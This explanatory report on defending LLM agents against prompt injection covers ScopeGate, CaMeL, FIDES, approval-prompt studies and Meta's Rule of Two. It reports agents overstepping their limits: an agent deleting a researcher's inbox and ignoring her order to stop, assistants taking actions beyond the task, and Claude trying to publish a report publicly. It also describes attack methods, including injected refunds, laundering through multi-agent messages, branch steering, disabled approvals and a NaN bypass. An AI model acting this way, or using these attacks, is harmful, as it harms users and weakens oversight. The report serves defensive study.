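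Developers can add their own checks, and LangChain offers an optional human approval step. The paper therefore presents the gap as a design choice that leaves checking to developers, and doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability. But when Mellafe Zuvic fed the attacker's call to LangChain in its default setup, LangChain changed a mock merchant's payout account. A similar test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

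The audit covers specific versions of public code, and Mellafe Zuvic tested no live services. Stripe also runs a remote MCP server, which may make further checks that an outsider can't see. A company that uses any remote connector usually has to take the provider's word for what the server does. Dantuluri and Sundi, who audited LangGraph separately, regard the two findings as supporting each other.

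### Two refunds through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also published ScopeGate, a small open-source program that sits between the model and its tools. It contains no language model. For each proposed call, it goes through the following checks in order:

1. Tool: the policy must list the tool, so a misspelled or newly added one fails.
2. Permitted values: if the policy restricts an argument, the value must be on its list.
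3. Amount ceiling: a payment or refund must be a finite number between zero and the limit.
4. Protection against repeats: a tool that changes something may need an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The surrounding program supplies this key, not the model.
5. Default denial: ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every check. It also denies the call if an error occurs along the way.

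Suppose an employee opens a complaint about order 8841. The company's own code looks up the order and, for this conversation, sets a policy that permits refunds only on that order, up to $90, and only to the card used to pay. The complaint contains a hidden instruction to refund $900 to a different card.

| Check | $90 to the original card | $900 to the attacker's card |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Passes | Passes |
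| Permitted values | Passes | Fails, because the card isn't on the list |
| Amount ceiling | Passes | Not reached |
| Protection against repeats | Passes, with a key for this refund | Not reached |
| Result | The refund goes through | The tool never runs |

An instruction that kept the original card but raised the amount would fail the third check. Ten separate refunds of $90 are harder to stop, because each is within the ceiling. ScopeGate checks only that a key is present. If the company's program creates one key for the whole order, the payment service should treat the other nine requests as repeats. But if it creates a new key for every call, all ten could go through.

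Limiting the number of tool calls gives further protection. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a similar checking service, counts the calls to each tool and denies any above a set limit. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such policies, counts an attempt against the quota even if the tool then fails, because the action may still have taken effect.

### How much do the test results prove?

ScopeGate allowed none of the 48 unauthorized calls in its first test, which used tricks such as invisible characters, look-alike letters, misspelled tool names and strange amounts. In a second test, an attacking model made 40 attempts and received the reason for each denial. ScopeGate denied all 29 attempts that were valid but unauthorized calls. Nine others were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless calls that it allowed. In a third test, it allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

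These are small samples. Even if the 10 legitimate calls were a random selection of a company's work, the result would be consistent with a true refusal rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company that issues 200 refunds a day would have about 50 refused.

A percentage is less informative for the attacks, because a fixed program gives the same answer to the same call every time, so an attacker who finds one gap can use it repeatedly. An early version of ScopeGate had such a gap. It checked only whether the amount was greater than the ceiling, so it let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value for which any greater-than test is false. The 48-call test exposed this mistake and Mellafe Zuvic fixed it, but a test like this can find only the gaps that somebody thought to look for.

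### Who writes the rules?

ScopeGate compares the account in each proposed call with a list that an injected instruction can't change, even if the instruction has changed the account in the call. If the model could edit the list, this protection would disappear, because the same instruction could make the model add the attacker's account first.

Mellafe Zuvic applies this to indirect routes as well, including rules that a model drafts before the system goes live. A company might ask an assistant to compile a list of approved supplier accounts from last year's invoices. If one invoice was forged, the attacker's account would be on the list and would pass every later check. This standard is stricter than PAuth's, which lets a language model turn the user's task into rules as long as the model sees no outside text.

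The rules also need protection from ordinary tampering. A coding agent that can run commands may be able to edit a policy file on its own computer. *aiAuthZ* therefore keeps the policy on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials to read or change it.

### What fixed rules can't decide

A list of permitted values works well for payout accounts, which a company knows in advance. But an assistant that answers new customers has to write to addresses that nobody has listed, so a strict list would stop it from doing its job. Allowing any address would give no protection.

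Free text is also hard to check, because a rule can restrict an email's recipient and length but can't list every acceptable message. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) studies calls that are valid in form but carry data they shouldn't. Its monitor searches a call's arguments for protected values and known transformations of them. A paraphrase of a confidential document would probably get past such a search.

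Some calls are harmful even though every value in them is acceptable. For example, the customer may not be owed the $90. In other cases the harm comes from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction gets the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the call still does what the user prohibited. Detecting this requires a record of where the file's contents came from.

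Some systems use a second model to judge calls that fixed rules can't settle. In *ToolFence* (2026), this model compares each call's arguments with the user's own request and is instructed to deny the call if unsure. In *MetaPermit* (2026), the model only answers set questions about the call by choosing from fixed options, and ordinary code applies the rules to its answers. For example, if Alice's assistant proposes paying Eve instead of Bob, the code uses the model's answers to deny the payment. An attacker would have to induce a combination of wrong answers, which should be harder than getting a model to output "allow". But MetaPermit's model also reads earlier tool results, which may contain the attacker's text.

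According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checker in auto mode sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see tool results, so instructions in a malicious web page can't reach it directly. It also doesn't see the agent's explanations, so a hijacked agent can't use them to justify an action. In tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user asked for.

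The 17% miss rate represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A model can assess cases that no fixed rule covers, but it makes mistakes that a fixed rule would not, so it makes sense to use fixed rules for amounts and accounts and a model for the rest.

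### Limiting where data can go

Egress control is a form of per-call authorization that limits where a system may send data. *aiAuthZ*, for example, can list the web addresses an agent may open and the people it may message, and can limit the size of what it writes. Its standard configuration denies anything the policy doesn't mention. A list of allowed addresses that left out the attacker's server would have stopped ZombieAgent.

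Data can also leave through permitted services. AgentForger's agent sent its findings to the attacker through the victim's own Outlook account. Similarly, a rule that permits github.com allows routine uploads to the team's private repository, but it also allows uploads to a public repository, which would publish the code.

A useful rule therefore has to name the repository, folder or recipient as well as the service. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the tool's checker now looks up whether a repository is public, private or trusted before an upload. The post also describes a leak that the checker prevented at Anthropic, with no attacker involved. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

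The company could allow the refund assistant to write only to the customer whose complaint it is handling. This would stop a hijacked assistant from forwarding the customer list to another address. But if the customer is the attacker, the only permitted address is the attacker's, and the three paths from a customer's message to a reply remain open.

The company could go further and send replies from a template, with blanks for the order number and the refund amount. If fixed code checks both values, the reply has almost no room for stolen data. The assistant could not answer unusual questions this way, so an employee would have to answer them.

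### What should an approval prompt show?

When neither a rule nor a model can be trusted to decide, the orchestrator can ask a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that some products ask only whether to allow an action, which gives users little information to decide with. Showing the exact command isn't always enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

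Hossain and colleagues tested how much it helps to give people better information. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt and had each person judge 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the person saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
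| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last prompt quotes the original restriction to summary totals. It names the file and the recipient, using a record of the agent's calls rather than the agent's description of them. It also shows that the file was built from raw invoice rows, with links to the steps as evidence. The person still has to decide whether sending the file is acceptable.

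Most of the improvement came from adding information. The final step only rearranged that information and may have had no effect, since the uncertainty range for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. People using the best prompt still approved about one in four harmful requests. They might do worse at work, where far fewer than half of requests are harmful.

A confirmation prompt can also show whether the user could undo the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends this, along with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. For example, a user can easily delete a mistaken draft but may not be able to recover money sent to a stranger.

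The approval must also apply to exactly what the person saw. Otherwise, a hijacked orchestrator could show a $90 refund and then submit one for $900. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* prevents this by tying the approval to a hash of the complete call. If any argument changes, the hash no longer matches and the approval is void.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a screening survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

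Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on routine approvals. If an approval step stops 13.6% of harmful actions, it reduces an expected loss of $50,000 to $43,200.

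People without a software background also approve many actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these (96 of 238). Some were arguably helpful, and nearly everyone allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Without that call, the rate falls to 32%, but about a third of the participants still let the assistant read private messages.

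Another group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant asked about an action outside the task, they approved it 66.8% of the time. The rules blocked fewer of these actions than asking about everything did. Yan placed some late recruits only in this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. The assistant overstepped without an attacker's help. People might be more suspicious of an attacker's requests, or less suspicious if the attacker worded them well.

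The obvious remedy is to ask the employee less often. Fixed rules could let the $90 refund through without a prompt and refuse any payment to an unlisted account, leaving them to decide only the cases in between. Anthropic's figures fit this approach, because its users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, so the gap doesn't measure vigilance alone.

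### Who can turn approval off?

An approval step works only if the orchestrator can't skip it, and telling the model to ask first doesn't ensure this. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and kept going when she told it to stop. The instruction was only text in the model's context, and no code blocked the deletions until she approved them.

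The agent also mustn't control the approval settings. AgentForger's injected prompt switched them off. *Agenra*'s design prevents this by letting the agent propose calls but not change the policy or issue approvals. Claude Code's auto mode checker has a rule against changes to the agent's own permission settings, but it depends on a model recognising the attempt.

Users also turn approval off themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions run without asking for approval. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A company could allow only an administrator to change the approval setting for payments and outgoing mail, and require a separate login to do so. That would also have blocked this step of AgentForger, because the builder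 had an ordinary employee's rights.

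## Can untrusted text be kept from steering privileged actions?

Fixed rules and approval prompts check an action after the model has chosen it, and by then the model may have read an attacker's text. Developers can instead build an orchestrator in which the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text. The orchestrator can also record where each value came from and restrict its use accordingly.

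### Two models instead of one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other outside text, but has no tools. An ordinary program passes values between them, and the privileged model sees only the names of those values.

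If an employee asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model has the program fetch the email and give it to the quarantined model. The program stores the summary as `$email-summary-1`, and the privileged model instructs the program to display `$email-summary-1` without receiving its text. If the email includes an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no mail tool.

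*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, pointed out a gap in this design. Willison (2025) accepts the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and explains it with the paper's example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes gets the quarantined model to return a different address. The privileged model sends the document there without seeing the address.

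The dual-LLM design protects the control flow (which actions run, and in what order) but not the data flow (the values passed between actions). *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) confirms both points in a formal model. An injection can't add a call to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the plan was already going to send.

### Sending Bob a document with CaMeL

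The DeepMind paper's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds labels and policies to control the data flow. Suppose Bob, who works for a customer, emails to ask for the current price list, and an employee tells the assistant, "Send Bob the document he asked for."

1. The privileged model writes a short program from the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen Bob's message. The program has steps to fetch the message, extract the document's name and the address to send it to, fetch the document, and send it.
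2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and fetches the message.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns the name and the address. The program can require a particular format, such as a valid email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The address comes from Bob's message, so the interpreter doesn't treat it as the employee's own choice.
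5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. The policy is a small function that examines the call and its labels, then allows or denies it.

The company's policy might let a document go only to people who already have permission to read it. If an attacker wrote part of Bob's message, the results would be as follows:

| What the attacker puts in the message | What happens |
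|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the customer list too | Nothing, because the program has no such step |
| The attacker's address as the place to send the document | The policy stops the email, because nobody at that address may read the price list |
| The name of the payroll file | The interpreter fetches the file, but the policy stops the email because Bob may not read it |
| The name of an old price list that Bob may read | Bob receives the old price list |
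| Text that stops the quarantined model from finding a document name | The task fails |

The attacker can therefore still cause mistakes, including costly ones, such as an order at last year's prices. If the attacker has taken over Bob's mailbox, even the correct document goes to the attacker.

The policy can also interfere with legitimate requests. People usually ask for documents they can't already open, so Bob may not have permission to read the price list. The system then has to refuse the employee's request or ask for approval. A busy employee may approve the attacker's address as readily as Bob's. The DeepMind paper acknowledges the burden of these approvals and of writing and maintaining policies. Willison welcomes CaMeL but is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

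CaMeL also has to trust the user's request and the tool descriptions, since the privileged model reads both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that CaMeL and Microsoft's similar systems share this assumption, so tool poisoning is outside their scope. AgentForger would probably have been outside it too, because the attacker's paragraph reached the builder as if the user had typed it.

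### CaMeL's results

The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents against prompt injection in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and Slack. It pairs ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, with attackers' goals, such as sending money elsewhere. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance.

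In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran a later test with newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among sub-agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each model. They compared three arrangements: no CaMeL, CaMeL in each agent separately, and their own extension, multi-CaMeL, which also protects the messages between agents.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
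|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two strongest models already resisted nearly all of these attacks, so they had little room to improve. But the attacks came from a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's record of zero successful attacks may not hold against an attacker who adapts. CaMeL has an advantage here because the model writes its program before the email arrives, so new wording in the email can't add a step.

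The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies, so the protection came from the fixed programs alone. The result is therefore little evidence of protection against attacks that change a value inside a program, such as Bob's address. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, note that earlier tests of such defences concentrated on attacks that add unwanted actions. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators, co-wrote both follow-up papers and works for a company called AI Sequrity, so neither paper is a fully independent check.

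CaMeL caused a larger drop in completed tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The drop was 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which suggests that better models can write better plans. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share by another 3.2 points on average. Kolluri and colleagues add that defences of this kind tend to use more tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

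Most of the failures happened because the agent had to plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected result can try another tool, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes a step for that result. In some runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the main agent's program did not detect the substitution and kept running.

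### Why several CaMeL agents can still be hijacked

All the successful attacks on separate CaMeL agents worked the same way. In one demonstration, a user asked an orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applicants. One sub-agent read the applicants' records from a database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to email the information to an outside address.

The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their programs correctly, but the orchestrator's message to a notification agent included the summary with the instruction inside it. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a program that sent the email as well as the Slack message. Triedman and colleagues found the same laundering in ordinary multi-agent systems.

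Multi-CaMeL divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. For example, the orchestrator's instruction might be to send `content` to Julie, with the summary passed separately as the value of `content`. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. CaMeL in each agent was enough to stop the OMNI-LEAK attack on a staff database in all five trials, because the attack depended on adding a query to the database agent's plan.

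The protection depends on accurate labels, and CaMeL's interpreter can miss some of the ways untrusted text affects a value. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" if a stranger's email mentions a deadline. When the email mentions none, the change never runs, and the interpreter may label "no" as trusted even though the email determined the value. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit this finding to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) and say that multi-CaMeL has the same weakness.

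Refusals can leak information too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who can see a refused call and its arguments may learn about private data from them. Reporting only the name of the refused tool was harmless in the case the paper analysed.

### FIDES

CaMeL writes its whole program at the start. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which chooses one action at a time and can use trusted results along the way. When a tool returns something untrusted, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

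Each value has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and a value made from both kinds of data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the value. If Anna, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, a summary of both gets the label

{Anna, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dev} = {Bob, Carol}.

The labels support two main policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. The second allows data to go only to people who are allowed to read it.

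The planning model may read the contents of a variable, but FIDES then treats all of the model's later decisions as untrusted and blocks actions that require trusted ones. To avoid this, the planning model can ask a quarantined model a question instead. This quarantined model is described in the same terms as Willison's.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They found that 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. Those 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the planning model from opening a variable, reading the attacker's instruction and carrying it out. No attacks succeeded with the checks on. These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had wrongly scored as successful attacks.

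The checks also stopped legitimate work:

| Setting | Tasks | Completed by an ordinary agent | By an ordinary agent with policy checks | By FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 21 | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across all tasks, the ordinary agent completed about 82% and FIDES about 52%. Part of the drop came from GPT-4o's difficulty working with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

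### Six design patterns

A company that needs an assistant for only one job can use a simpler design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. It proposes six patterns for agents with narrower purposes. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

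| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model can't read the results of the actions it chooses | The choice among the permitted actions, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | Tool results can't add actions to the plan | The content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document can't use harmful tools or affect how other models read the rest | The answer about that document |
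| Dual LLM | The model with tools can't read untrusted text, and the model that reads it can't use tools | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | Outside text can't change the program after the model has written it | The values in the program, and which of its branches runs |
| Context minimisation | The user's prompt can't stay in the context after it has served its purpose | The first action, which still depends on the prompt |

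CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. Map-reduce suits jobs that involve many documents. When an assistant collects a month's invoices, for instance, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly included, as a fake invoice could be, but it can't make the assistant collect other files.

Context minimisation addresses attacks by the user, which most of the other patterns do not prevent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search, deletes the customer's words, and writes its reply from the search results alone.

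The choice of pattern depends on what the assistant is for. The paper applies the patterns to ten imagined applications. It suggests an action selector or context minimisation for a customer service chatbot, while an email and calendar assistant could use plan-then-execute, two models or a program.

### When the plan depends on the message

The most serious objection to these designs is that many useful tasks can't be planned without reading the outside text. A fixed list of actions written in advance would often be wrong for a task like "deal with this customer's message".

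Costa and colleagues tried to measure how common such tasks are. They call a task data dependent if no single sequence of actions would complete it for all possible data. By their classification, only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data dependent, but these include 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks. AgentDojo's designers chose the tasks, so it is unknown whether real office work has a similar mix.

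One reply is that a plan can contain branches. The refund assistant's program could work like this:

1. The quarantined model reads the message and chooses one of four answers: refund, replacement, apology or other.
2. If the answer is "refund", the quarantined model also extracts the order number.
3. Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the sender, then takes the amount and the original card from the order record.
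4. The program issues the refund and sends a standard reply. If the answer in the first step was "other", it passes the message to an employee.

An instruction to refund $900 to a different card has no effect, because the program never takes an amount or a card from the message. The attacker can influence only the choice among four actions, which is at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A customer who lies about a broken product may still get a $90 refund, but the same lie might work on a human employee.

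FIDES can use a similar method without writing the whole plan in advance. It can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list, and then let the planning model read it. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. The planning model has still read something that a stranger influenced, so the company needs a policy that permits this exception. Costa and colleagues didn't use limited answers in their AgentDojo test.

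Branches and limited answers work when the developer or the model can foresee the possibilities, but not when the outside text is itself a list of things to do. Several AgentDojo banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design, because the program can't distinguish an instruction in a genuine bill from one written by an attacker.

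For those tasks, Kolluri and colleagues involve the user. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the planning model information about the policies so that it can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. When the model needs to read an untrusted message, it can prompt the user to endorse the message as trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

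With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without asking a person anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES but needed about 19 approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with about 37 for FIDES.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that this is the fairer comparison because an ordinary agent completes more tasks only if it is allowed to act without approval or has a person checking its work. A system that tracks its data can safely skip many of those checks. The argument is strongest for companies that already require approval for every important action. A company that lets its assistant run unsupervised would mostly see fewer tasks completed.

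The results also assume that people would recognise and stop any harmful action, which Hossain and colleagues' volunteers often failed to do. Endorsement makes each decision matter more, because one mistaken endorsement lets the assistant carry out everything the attacker asked for in that email. The instruction may also be in text that the user can't see.

### Working through a screen

Planning ahead is harder still for an agent that operates a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. It can't predict where a button will be or whether a pop-up will cover it. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planning model write a program with many fallback branches. A second model checks the screen for conditions such as a visible cookie notice.

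The programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

An attacker can also exploit a program's existing branches, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The attacker added no new step, because the program already had a legitimate one for dismissing cookie notices. The agent followed that step, clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

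Policies are less useful here than in Bob's case. The instruction `send_email` has a clear meaning that a policy can check, but a click at a point on the screen could open a menu or delete a file. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each location. They also designed attacks to defeat both checks, and expect any such defence to work only some of the time.

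### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a company can apply before building anything. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property covers making changes as well as communicating.

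Applied to the company assistant with six connectors, the rule gives these results:

| Assistant | A | B | C | May it run without supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six connectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mail, customer database and payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Documents, customer database and payments | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mail and customer database, read only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
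| Web only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The refund task needs the second assistant in the table, so the rule requires supervision for every refund. This is cautious, but it applies the same requirement to a $90 refund on a verified order as to a $50,000 payment to a stranger. A fixed limit on the amount and recipient might count as the "reliable" check that Meta allows in place of a person.

An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm, although Meta's diagram, as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it, labels any combination of two "Safe". Suppose an assistant reads public issues (A) and posts comments on the company's public project (C), but has no access to private data. If hijacked, it could still post links to malicious software under the company's name.

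Meta could answer that the company's public account is a sensitive system, which would give the assistant all three properties. But if every account that can do damage counts as sensitive, an agent with A and C nearly always has B too. The rule then requires supervision for any agent that reads outside text and can act on it, which is sensible but stricter than the diagram suggests.

The other two combinations also have risks. The read-only assistant with mail and the customer database has A and B, and could include an attacker's bank details in a summary for an employee, who then pays the attacker. An assistant with B and C reads nothing from strangers, but it can still delete the wrong records. Meta is more careful in its text than in its diagram. It promises only to avoid the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and lists false information and agent mistakes among the remaining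 problems.

The limit applies to one session. Planted notes can carry over from earlier sessions, so a company would have to count an assistant's memory under A. Meta allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. For example, it could research something on the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

### Use in products

There is little public evidence that major products separate planning from untrusted text as CaMeL does. Kolluri and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot relied on human confirmation before consequential actions. For example, Copilot's chat in Microsoft's code editor could read files without approval but needed it to use other tools.

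Some products use part of the idea. Claude Code's auto mode hides tool results from its checker, but the model that proposes the actions still reads them. Archestra, which builds software for running agents, discusses the dual-LLM pattern in an account of developing its own product, but the account doesn't show how well the pattern works for customers.

Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES, and code for both CaMeL follow-ups is also available. But the figures for all these systems come from benchmarks, where someone has already labelled the data and written the policies. A company would have to do that work for its own mailboxes, folders and databases, and a wrong label could let an attack through or stop an employee from doing a routine task.
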